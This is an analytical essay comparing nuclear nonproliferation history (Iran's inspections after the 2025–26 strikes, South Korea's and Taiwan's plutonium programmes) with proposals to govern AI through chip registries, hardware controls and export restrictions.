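On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts that the Israeli attacks began that morning and made the visit impossible. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The attacks destroyed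 or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the Board passed a resolution asking Iran for information on its uranium and centrifuges. The foreign minister blamed the resolution, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that, according to the agency, Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement before then.

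In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The vehicles could have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or doing something unrelated. The IAEA asked to inspect the complex, but Iran refused, saying the site had been illegally attacked.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, two days after Grossi had attended American-Iranian talks in Geneva. The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and started a wider war. In June the United States and Iran signed an interim memorandum to end the war. According to Azernews' *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026), American officials said the memorandum would require Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. Dilution would have undone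 the separative work and restored much of the warning time.

The dilution did not take place. The memorandum allowed 60 days to negotiate a permanent settlement, but within a week the parties disagreed about inspections. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that Grossi expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, while Tehran insisted on a final deal first. By Iran's account, the United States broke the memorandum three weeks after the signing and resumed its attacks.

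On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, China, Russia and Niger voted against, and eight abstained (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). New sanctions are unlikely because China and Russia can veto them.

The IAEA's report of 13 November described little progress. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but had not returned to any of the bombed sites. They still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. The agency was therefore "not able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted declared material (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). By then inspectors had gone 17 months without verifying uranium that they should check every month. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses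 Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) rightly stresses that 440.9 kg is a historical estimate, although news reports often present it as the current stock.

### Iran's reasons and the Western reply

Iran says it cannot allow inspections while it is under threat. In a November letter to the IAEA, it cited the American president's public threats to attack its nuclear facilities again, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. Iran says it will resume full safeguards once conditions permit.

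In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), bases the legal argument on two articles of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which let a state suspend an obligation if unforeseen events make it impossible or fundamentally change the circumstances. He argues that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible" and that the agency accepted this when it withdrew its own inspectors for safety reasons. He blames the war for the agency's loss of knowledge and adds that inspectors have never reported so much as a gram of Iran's material as diverted.

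Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, replied for the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The four governments accept that safety concerns have affected inspections, but cite the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out. They hold that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and they point out that the Board delayed the referral for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the four accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November.

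Iran has a serious security concern about inspections, because confirming where its uranium is could help someone bomb it. Thorough monitoring under the Baruch Plan would have raised the same problem for the Soviet Union. Two of the governments asking Iran to readmit inspectors cannot easily dismiss this concern, since one bombed the sites and the other is its close ally. The IAEA promises confidentiality, but Iran cannot be certain that the agency's member states will not learn the locations by other means.

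But the concern does not justify everything Iran has refused. The agency counts 13 declared facilities that were unaffected by the attacks of June 2025, but in the months before its June 2026 report it had access only to the ones at Bushehr. Iran let inspectors in there even though the site had been attacked that spring, with damage 350 metres from the reactor. The agency also offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, which would not have required anyone to enter a bombed building, and Iran refused. Access may be impossible at some sites for now, but this cannot explain the lack of any report on the rest.

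Najafi's point about the missing gram is true but proves little. Inspectors have not seen the uranium since June 2025, so they would have nothing to report even if Iran had moved or lost it.

### Did the strikes help more than the measurements?

For about twenty years, other governments could see how close Iran was to having material for a bomb. They could measure the danger in kilograms and weeks, base an agreement on those figures and watch that agreement fail. Few other dangerous technologies can be measured so precisely. But the measurements did not stop Iran from enriching. After 2021, governments could see the stock of uranium enriched to 60% growing, and four years of warning led to no new agreement.

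The strikes severely damaged Iran's known plants. FDD argues that the strikes set Iran back further than diplomacy ever did and that, for the first time since 2006, Iran is not enriching uranium. Iranian officials have also said that enrichment has stopped, but the IAEA cannot confirm this. The agency lost the ability to monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, more than four years before the strikes began, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has made since then or where they are.

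This matters more because of the 60% uranium. A country starting from natural uranium would need thousands of centrifuges and a good deal of time. If Iran still has the stock and can reach it, it needs far fewer centrifuges, which Iran Watch notes would make a secret plant smaller and easier to hide. The strikes therefore probably did the most damage to Iran's ability to produce enriched uranium in bulk and the least to its shortest route to a weapon. Much of the stock may instead be buried or ruined, which would make FDD's assessment much more credible, but nobody outside Iran can say with confidence which is true.

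Even if inspectors return, they may never recover all they knew about Iran's nuclear material. The IAEA uses "continuity of knowledge" to mean an unbroken record of what material a state has and where it is, kept with measurements, seals and cameras. If inspectors dug out the containers and found 400 kg of the 60% uranium, the missing 41 kg would contain almost 25 kg of U-235, about one SQ. It might have escaped from a broken container, it might still lie under a collapsed tunnel, or someone might have taken it. Inspectors would have to work out what happened from the damaged buildings and whatever records Iran chose to keep.

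## South Korea and Taiwan: how much did control of material explain?

South Korea and Taiwan both tried to get plutonium for nuclear weapons, and both stopped without a war and before they had enough for a bomb. Both had a motive and capable engineers, so they are good cases for testing how much control of fissile material explains. But its effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures, because the United States, which was both a protector and an important nuclear supplier, tended to withhold technology, make threats and offer reassurance at about the same time.

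### South Korea's French plant

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. The historian Se Young Jang considers this a major catalyst for the secret nuclear weapons programme that President Park Chung-hee started soon afterwards (cited in Burr, 2017, *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified American documents).

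Park's officials could not reprocess fuel from American reactors without American consent, so they looked for other suppliers. In January 1972 they approached two American companies and a Japanese one about reprocessing technology, and the United States objected. By May they were talking to France (Choi and Lee, 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*), so the American refusal had delayed them by about four months.

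South Korea turned to Canada, which was selling heavy-water power reactors. It also wanted a Canadian research reactor of the type that had made India's plutonium. After India's test in 1974, Canada ended the talks on the research reactor and made ratification of the Nonproliferation Treaty a condition of selling the power reactors. South Korea ratified the treaty in the spring of 1975. That April it signed a contract for a reprocessing plant with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN).

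South Korean officials called the plant a training laboratory. American officials calculated that it could separate 20 kg of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities, if it ran for a year without interruption. South Korea's ambassador in Washington, who had argued that the plant was too small to matter, conceded that this figure was "devastating".

South Korea's purchase of the plutonium plant was legal, and the IAEA's Board approved safeguards for it in September 1975. But Myron Kratzer, a State Department official, told a South Korean visitor that the basic concern was having a plutonium plant in the country at all, however well the safeguards worked. The United States asked South Korea to cancel the contract and warned that Congress would otherwise refuse to finance the country's second American power reactor. The financing involved $249 million in credits, according to a State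 Department memo in the National Security Archive's collection. South Korean ministers refused repeatedly that autumn, complaining that Japan was buying a much larger plant from France and had not even ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

South Korea gave way in January 1976. On 2 December 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had decided to take the American demand to the prime minister and, if necessary, to Park. About a week later, SGN told South Korea's atomic energy institute that the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was withholding approval because he doubted that the plant was only for peaceful purposes. Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave up when it saw that France would not fulfil the contract. The timing fits, since South Korea had resisted American threats for months while the French seller still seemed willing. But the threats were growing at the same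 time, and Canada was also withholding its reactors until South Korea gave assurances that it would not build the plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023).

France's refusal kept the reprocessing plant out of South Korea, but the United States had to persuade France first. A French official had told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing and that France would accept cancellation if someone compensated SGN. Giscard wanted South Korea to cancel the contract itself, because French nationalists would have attacked him for obeying Washington. He also wanted American help with missiles and a powerful computer.

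It is harder to say how much American protection contributed. President Ford assured Park that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay, and many historians think this persuaded him to accept the terms. Others think Park was already willing to give up the plant and was holding out for more in return. Two members of the White House staff had warned Kissinger in 1975 that South Korea's basic incentives to build a weapon would remain even if the United States stopped the sale. They seem to have been right, since Park probably still wanted a bomb for some time after the cancellation, though he had no source of plutonium. The Carnegie Endowment dates the formal suspension of the weapons programme to December 1976, eleven months after the cancellation, and Hayes and Moon, in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, date Park's failed strategy from 1972 to 1978.

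### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan already had a suitable reactor, which it had bought from Canada and which was the same model as India's. American intelligence estimated in 1972 that it could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Taiwan still needed a way to separate the plutonium, and Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, documents its repeated attempts to get one:

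- In 1973 Taiwan discussed a reprocessing plant with Belgian and French companies. After an American team visited, the foreign minister said that Taiwan had dropped the idea.
- In 1976 the Americans found evidence of another attempt. In September Taiwan promised to stop all activities related to reprocessing.
- By January 1977 Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch company about the same technology. Inspectors also found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover.

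The Carter administration now wanted more than promises, and in March 1977 it told Taiwan to suspend the reactor, transfer all its plutonium to the United States, end its work on enrichment and heavy water, and place every present and future nuclear plant under an agreement with the United States. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo accepted in April. The next year, an American team saw signs of secret enrichment work at a military institute, and the United States protested again. Chiang complained that it was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

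The United States was reducing its protection in the same period. It moved diplomatic recognition to Beijing in January 1979 and let its defence treaty with Taiwan expire a year later. If the alliance had been holding Taiwan back, Taiwan's interest in a bomb should have grown afterwards, and some evidence suggests it did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* describes a fairly large plutonium separation plant that Taiwan was secretly building in the 1980s. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to develop the ability to produce weapons within three to six months, the longest the army thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. But the 1977 agreement had only interrupted the weapons work, so the end of the treaty cannot be the whole explanation.

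After failing to buy a complete reprocessing plant in the 1970s, Taiwan bought equipment piece by piece, mainly from European suppliers, and built its own. Export controls had delayed it by years but had not prevented it from getting a plant. The Americans learned of the new plant from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, who defected in January 1988. Chiang, by then president, died the same month. According to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Chang's intelligence led the United States to press Taiwan to shut the programme down. Taiwan closed the reactor and filled the separation plant with concrete. Burr reports that Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium.

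Taiwan gave way even though it still feared China and did not fully trust the Americans to defend it. The Institute for Science and International Security attributes this to dependence, since Taiwan stood to lose its closest ally, imports for its defence and civil industries, and the enriched uranium that fuelled its power stations. The ability to cut off that uranium was a form of control over nuclear material, although the uranium was unsuitable for weapons.

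| Episode | Refusal by suppliers | American threats | American protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1972–1976 | Decisive for the plant, once France joined in | Reactor credits and nuclear cooperation | Ford promised to keep troops and nuclear weapons there |
| Taiwan, 1973–1978 | Taiwan got no complete plant | Nuclear cooperation and fuel | Weakening |
| Taiwan, 1980s | Delayed the plant but did not prevent it | Fuel, trade and defence imports | No treaty after 1979 |

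American threats were the only element that was strong in all three episodes, so they probably deserve the most credit. But the Americans also needed something specific to demand. They could ask South Korea to cancel a contract and Taiwan to close a reactor, then check that each country had done so. If a bomb had required only a design and skilled people, the Americans would have had to demand that Park and Chiang change their minds, with no way to check whether they had.

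### Countries that did not want the bomb

Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, argues in Asterisk that only nine countries have the bomb because most governments weighed its benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. In 1963, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara named eight countries that might have the bomb within a decade. China, India, Israel and South Africa eventually built it. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden did not, although all four had working centrifuges at some point.

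Some governments saw no use for nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister who said that building a bomb would be stupid because Brazil faced no threats. But the cost of making fissile material also affects whether a government thinks a bomb is worth building. The same book quotes Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, as saying in 1974 that with adequate conventional arms Pakistan would not divert "vast resources" to a nuclear programme. If HEU had been cheap and freely available, some governments that decided against a bomb might have decided differently.

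Alliances explain much of the nuclear restraint of Germany and Japan, which had powerful enemies and American protection. But they do not fully explain restraint, because Britain and France were both members of NATO when they tested their first bombs. An ally also cannot always offer what a nervous government wants. Kissinger's staff thought South Korea wanted a long-term nuclear guarantee that the United States could not give.

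In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) puts more weight on the fear of punishment. He argues that countries that depend on the United States for trade or security don't start weapons programmes because they have the most to lose from sanctions. The countries that do start are those best able to withstand sanctions. Miller argues that this selection effect makes sanctions look ineffective, since they have rarely stopped a programme already under way. He supports this with global data from 1950 to 2000 and with the South Korean and Taiwanese cases. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

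The argument is persuasive, but the effect of sanctions is hard to separate from that of material controls. American sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, just as the Nuclear Suppliers Group published its guidelines and more countries were joining the Nonproliferation Treaty. The sanctions were also tied to the production of material. American laws of 1976 and 1977 restricted aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing equipment, so buying a plant could trigger sanctions long before anyone had a bomb.

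Hymans's explanation, bad management, does not fit these two cases well. South Korea and Taiwan were quickly building modern industries, and there is no obvious reason their engineers would have failed at reprocessing. Bad management may explain more about dictators such as Gaddafi. Way and Weeks (2012) argue that regimes built around one ruler have stronger motives to seek nuclear weapons and fewer constraints on doing so. If such rulers also tend to ruin the institutions they need, the governments that most want a bomb will often be bad at building one.

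### What the statistics add

Political scientists have tried to separate these causes by comparing many countries. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, covered 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and distinguished three stages: exploring nuclear weapons, pursuing them and acquiring them. They mainly used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country that has not yet entered a stage will do so in a given year. Countries with serious rivals were more likely to seek weapons, and countries with a great-power guarantee or close ties to the world economy were less likely to. Economic growth raised the risk in poor countries and slightly lowered it in rich ones.

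Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, distinguished having a weapons programme from having a weapon. Their 2007 article used regression models for the years 1939 to 1992 and an index of each country's ability to make a bomb, based partly on uranium deposits, electricity and trained engineers. Security threats and technical capability both made a programme more likely. Treaty members were less likely to have one, but countries that did not want weapons were presumably also more willing to join.

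Two studies from 2009 came closer to addressing material. Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries with more of them were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they were in military disputes. Matthew Kroenig looked only at "sensitive" assistance, such as help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and found that countries which received it were more likely to acquire weapons. Israel, for example, bought a reactor and a reprocessing plant from France in the late 1950s and had a bomb by 1967. South Korea later tried to buy from France too, but it got nothing and never built a bomb.

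In 2009 Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan criticised the data, pointing out that researchers disagreed about when many programmes began and ended. For South Korea, whether assistance came before the weapons programme also depends on which agreement a researcher counts. The country signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in 1956, long before Park wanted a bomb, but it sought the French agreement because he wanted one. In Taiwan, too, the defence ministry had a plan in 1967 to acquire plutonium, before the Canadian reactor was running.

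The small number of cases is another difficulty. Singh and Way's 154 countries provide at most about 8,600 country-years, and only nine countries had built a weapon by 2000, or roughly one chance in a thousand per country per year. If foreign assistance tripled that chance, a country's likelihood of getting a weapon within 20 years would rise from about 2% to about 6%, so the great majority of recipients would still not build one in that time. Changing the dates of two or three programmes can therefore change the result. Mark Bell tested the usual explanations for proliferation again in 2016 and found that few of them reliably improved predictions.

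In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller accepts that a civil nuclear programme makes a country more able to build a bomb, but argues that it also makes a weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. Both points held in South Korea and Taiwan, where the governments used their civil programmes as their excuse for wanting plutonium and the United States drew much of its leverage from those programmes.

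None of these studies measures how well governments controlled fissile material, so they cannot show how much difference the control made. They do cast doubt on any single-cause explanation.

### How the explanations combine

Control of material probably works mainly by making other pressures effective. Park and General Hau still wanted a bomb, but both governments had to spend years on large plants and look abroad for equipment. This gave the United States time to discover the programs and something to demand. Its threats then worked because both governments needed American help for other things.

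By this account, control of material explains only part of the gap between the nine nuclear powers and the number people once feared. South Korea, Taiwan, Libya and Iraq would most plausibly have joined the nine if plutonium or HEU had been easy to get. All four wanted a weapon at some point, and none had the material when pressure or war ended its programme. Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden would probably have gone without weapons anyway. The estimate of four more nuclear powers is rough, and it leaves out governments that never tried because they knew how hard the material was to make.

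Pakistan is the best evidence against this account. Its programme was slow, other governments knew about it, and it depended on foreign purchases, yet it succeeded. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan's help there. Time and a target for pressure are of little use to a government that wants something else more. If most programmes that outsiders discovered early had ended like Pakistan's, the delay would deserve very little credit.

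New archival evidence could also weaken this conclusion. If a document showed that Park had decided to stop before France or the United States pressured him, control of material would explain much less. Park's own papers may not have survived, and the main American intelligence study of the South Korean programme, from January 1975, was still secret when Burr wrote in 2017. Control of material would also explain much less if a country that depended on American protection built a centrifuge plant entirely with its own parts, as Kemp thinks most could, and had enough HEU for a bomb before anyone noticed.

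## AI chips as the proposed counterpart of uranium

When American officials pressed South Korea and Taiwan over plutonium, they could make a specific demand and check whether it was met. A government that wanted to slow another country's AI research automation would need a similarly specific and verifiable target, and most people who have looked for one have settled on chips. Developers train and run AI systems on the same specialised chips, and need still more of them for research experiments. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them, refuse to sell them, or look for the buildings that house them.

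### From ore to uranium, from chips to models

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the comparison as two production lines.

| Stage | Uranium | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Making the input | Mines and mills turn ore into yellowcake | Factories turn raw materials into chips |
| Processing | Centrifuge plants enrich the uranium | Data centres use the chips to train a model |
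| Product | Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium | A model below or above some level of capability |

Each step is slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor it. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could use serial numbers, tamper-proofing, inspections and satellite images to track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre, much as they track uranium.

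The analogy between chips and uranium is inexact, as the appendix acknowledges. Centrifuges change the uranium that passes through them, whereas chips process data during training and are not themselves changed. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. This is a bigger problem than the appendix suggests, because small teams could develop centrifuges, which made them a poor chokepoint. The case for controlling chips depends on their being much harder to make than centrifuges, which they currently are.

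Sastry and colleagues concede several other limits. Enriched uranium has a narrow set of uses, while a capable model has many. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border, and many of the IAEA's techniques would not work on them. The nuclear rules took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises, and remain a patchwork.

The most serious limit concerns model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, someone with moderate expertise can run the model without the huge number of chips used to train it. By contrast, published information about weapon design has rarely been enough for anyone to build a bomb.

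### What people have built on the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The comparison between chips and fissile material appears mainly in the works on security, several of which look for chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Hatz selected works that use the nuclear precedent, so the sample does not measure how much of the whole field relies on it. However, Hatz finds that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk and international security.

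According to Hatz, these works mostly use the nuclear precedent to describe rivalry between states, to warn about what fails, or to get a hearing for radical ideas. Few simply copy a nuclear rule. One revives the Acheson-Lilienthal plan for international control. Another would combine chip controls with deterrence, in which rival powers threaten to disable each other's most dangerous AI projects. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have its members regulate advanced AI, share the benefits and restrict supplies to non-members. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, an awkward model because that programme opened the way to the sale of the reactor that made India's plutonium.

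Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, works out a chip agreement in more detail. An international agency would set safety standards for the largest AI training runs and check that countries enforce them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that pass. Belfield would build it up in four phases:

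1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and sellers report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. A paper trail records who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks. If a chip disappears, its last recorded holder has to answer for it.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, which might report their location or limit how many can work together.
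4. Members stop selling to countries that do not take part.

This resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule, which made safeguards on a country's whole nuclear industry a condition of sale. Belfield expects some countries, perhaps Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, to make a similar complaint about an unfair divide between those who may have the technology and those who may not. The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous data centres. Belfield accepts that much better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make the plan far less attractive.

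*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that could stop any training run above a set size. The proposal would combine a global registry, limits on chip production, and hardware that halts after a permitted number of calculations. Some of that hardware does not exist yet.

### Chips and the seven properties

Training or running any large AI model requires chips, but not a particular type. A developer can use more of a slower type, and Sastry and colleagues see no basic technical reason why someone could not link many gaming processors, with some loss of performance. A bomb-maker can use plutonium instead of HEU, but both are scarce. Specialised AI models can also need much less computation than large general ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used less than a hundredth as much as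 GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

Chips most resemble fissile material in how hard they are to produce. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Belfield writes that this supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. No small team could repeat that, but a government with China's resources and motives eventually might, just as the Soviet Union built its own bomb despite the American attempt to monopolise uranium ore.

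The same concentration means there are very few suppliers. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chip production have only one. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are all on friendly terms. Agreement should therefore be easier than it was for the nuclear suppliers in London in 1975, but China, the main rival, is not among them. The Soviet Union helped to found the suppliers' group because it too wanted fewer nuclear powers. The United States aims its chip controls chiefly at China, so China has little reason to help enforce them and a strong reason to make its own chips.

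Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate items with serial numbers, so a registry would avoid the measurement errors that occur at a plant like Rokkasho. But inspectors could not tell from a complete count what the owner is doing with the chips, whereas they can tell from a sample taken at an enrichment plant how far the operator has enriched the uranium.

Large data centres are also easy to find. Belfield expects that the biggest training run of 2030 could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared site. In this respect a data centre is more like the old diffusion plant at Oak Ridge than like a hall of centrifuges. However, inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling by electricity use alone, and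 Ansari found no published estimate of how often such a test would raise a false alarm. Developers have also trained fairly small models across several continents over ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether they can do this with the most capable models.

Chips would give inspectors much less evidence of past activity than nuclear material does. Inspectors used plutonium dust from Yongbyon to estimate roughly when North Korea had separated the plutonium. A chip used to train a forbidden model last year may look exactly like one used only to answer customers' questions. Ansari judges that methods for proving what a chip has computed still need basic research and development.

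AI chips are easier to separate from consumer electronics than from ordinary business use. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls could exempt phones and laptops. But companies buy the controlled chips by the million for ordinary business, and the same chip can run a customer-service chatbot and automate AI research on the same day. There is no threshold for separating these uses, not even an imperfect one like the 20% enrichment line for uranium.

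Outsiders get some warning when a data centre is built, but almost none when its use changes. A country with reactor fuel needs months to turn it into weapon components, while the owner of a data centre can switch it from serving customers to research by changing the software. Denying new chips after such a switch still has an effect, but a slow one. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them out of date within years or even months. A country has to keep buying chips to stay at the frontier, whereas a stock of HEU remains just as dangerous over time.

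### If 1% of the chips went missing

A registry would inevitably have gaps. Suppose it lists 10 million chips, each as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023. That figure is illustrative, and the real stock is probably larger. If inspectors cannot trace 1% of the listed chips, 100,000 are missing.

Training time follows from a simple division:

**Training time = calculations needed ÷ (number of chips × calculations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved)**

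Sastry and colleagues give an H100's speed as 990 trillion calculations a second, assume training achieves 30% of this, and put GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. The last column below uses 10²⁶ calculations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run.

| Missing chips | Source of the number | Time to train a model of GPT-4's size | Time for 10²⁶ calculations |
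|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | A threshold in the American rule of November 2026 | 2.8 years | 14 years |
| 50,000 | Chips that Nvidia at first could not find in a 2025 audit | 16 days | 11 weeks |
| 100,000 | 1% of the imaginary registry | 8 days | 6 weeks |

*China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance" for some data-centre access. An H100 scores about 15,840 on that scale, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. This is the nearest thing to a significant quantity for chips, although officials chose it to regulate trade, not because 760 chips are enough for anything in particular. If 760 chips count as one significant quantity, a 1% gap in the registry amounts to about 130, compared with the roughly 30 that the yearly balance at Rokkasho could miss.

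The table shows the worst case, in which one owner has all the missing chips in a single well-connected data centre. Most gaps in a real registry would probably come from broken chips, late paperwork and small resales. If 100,000 missing chips were scattered among thousands of owners, they would be of little use for training a large model. Inspectors would therefore need to know whether the missing chips had anything in common, such as a buyer or a shipping route.

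Chips are a concern for running AI research systems as well as for training them. If one copy of a system needed eight chips, 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies at once, day and night. Chips can also be reused, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. A data centre that trains a model in eight days can start training another the next day.

However, the missing chips would not be enough to catch up with the leading developers. Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations is possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents. The 100,000 missing chips would take more than 200 years to complete that run.

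### A dangerous quantity that shrinks

Critics dispute the IAEA's figure of 8 kg, but the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is not expected to change much from year to year. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train models and as chips get faster. For illustration, if a dangerous capability took 100,000 of today's chips and better algorithms halved the requirement each year, it would take 25,000 of the same chips after two years. The halving rate is assumed, not measured.

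| Years from now | Chips needed | Dangerous quantities in 100,000 missing chips | Plutonium in one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 | 8 kg |
| 1 | 50,000 | 2 | 8 kg |
| 3 | 12,500 | 8 | 8 kg |
| 5 | 3,125 | 32 | 8 kg |

A registry that could barely detect one dangerous quantity of chips at the start would miss up to 32 such quantities five years later, even if inspectors counted as accurately as before. To keep up, inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually equipment that universities and small companies own.

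Sastry and colleagues accept that progress will erode controls on chips, but they distinguish a fixed level of capability from the leading level. The number of chips needed to reach a fixed level falls over time, while the number needed to build each year's best model has been rising. If the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, controlling large data centres can work for as long as more chips keep producing better models. But the controls only delay a danger that comes from reaching a certain level, because many people will eventually be able to reach it.

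AI research automation could be dangerous in two ways. A country might want its automated researchers to outpace a rival's, and for that it needs as many chips as it can get. But if the main worry is that AI systems will begin to improve their successors with little human help, the first developer to reach that point needs a great many chips, and later developers need fewer. Chip controls could slow this decline in the number of chips needed a little, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, as Sastry and colleagues note.

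The same distinction complicates rule-writing. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ because ordinary models keep growing, and a warning that efficient models below the threshold can now be just as capable as those above it. The threshold should rise over time if it is meant to catch the leading models, but fall if it is meant to catch a fixed danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the threshold regularly, lowering it whenever a model reaches a given score on standard tests with less computation. That is sensible, but the IAEA has never had to renegotiate its significant quantities every year, and its members have found even one revision too contentious.

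### Four years of export controls

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and added more restrictions a year later. The rules define controlled chips by performance and cover the machines that make them. Japan and the Netherlands, which supply much of that machinery, joined the controls. Belfield judged in 2024 that the controls had mostly succeeded and that smuggling was relatively small.

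That judgement looks too optimistic now. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

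Nvidia's method of counting those 50,000 chips was a poor substitute for safeguards, whatever happened to them. Nvidia was checking its own customer, so unlike the IAEA, it had a commercial interest in finding that nothing was missing. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

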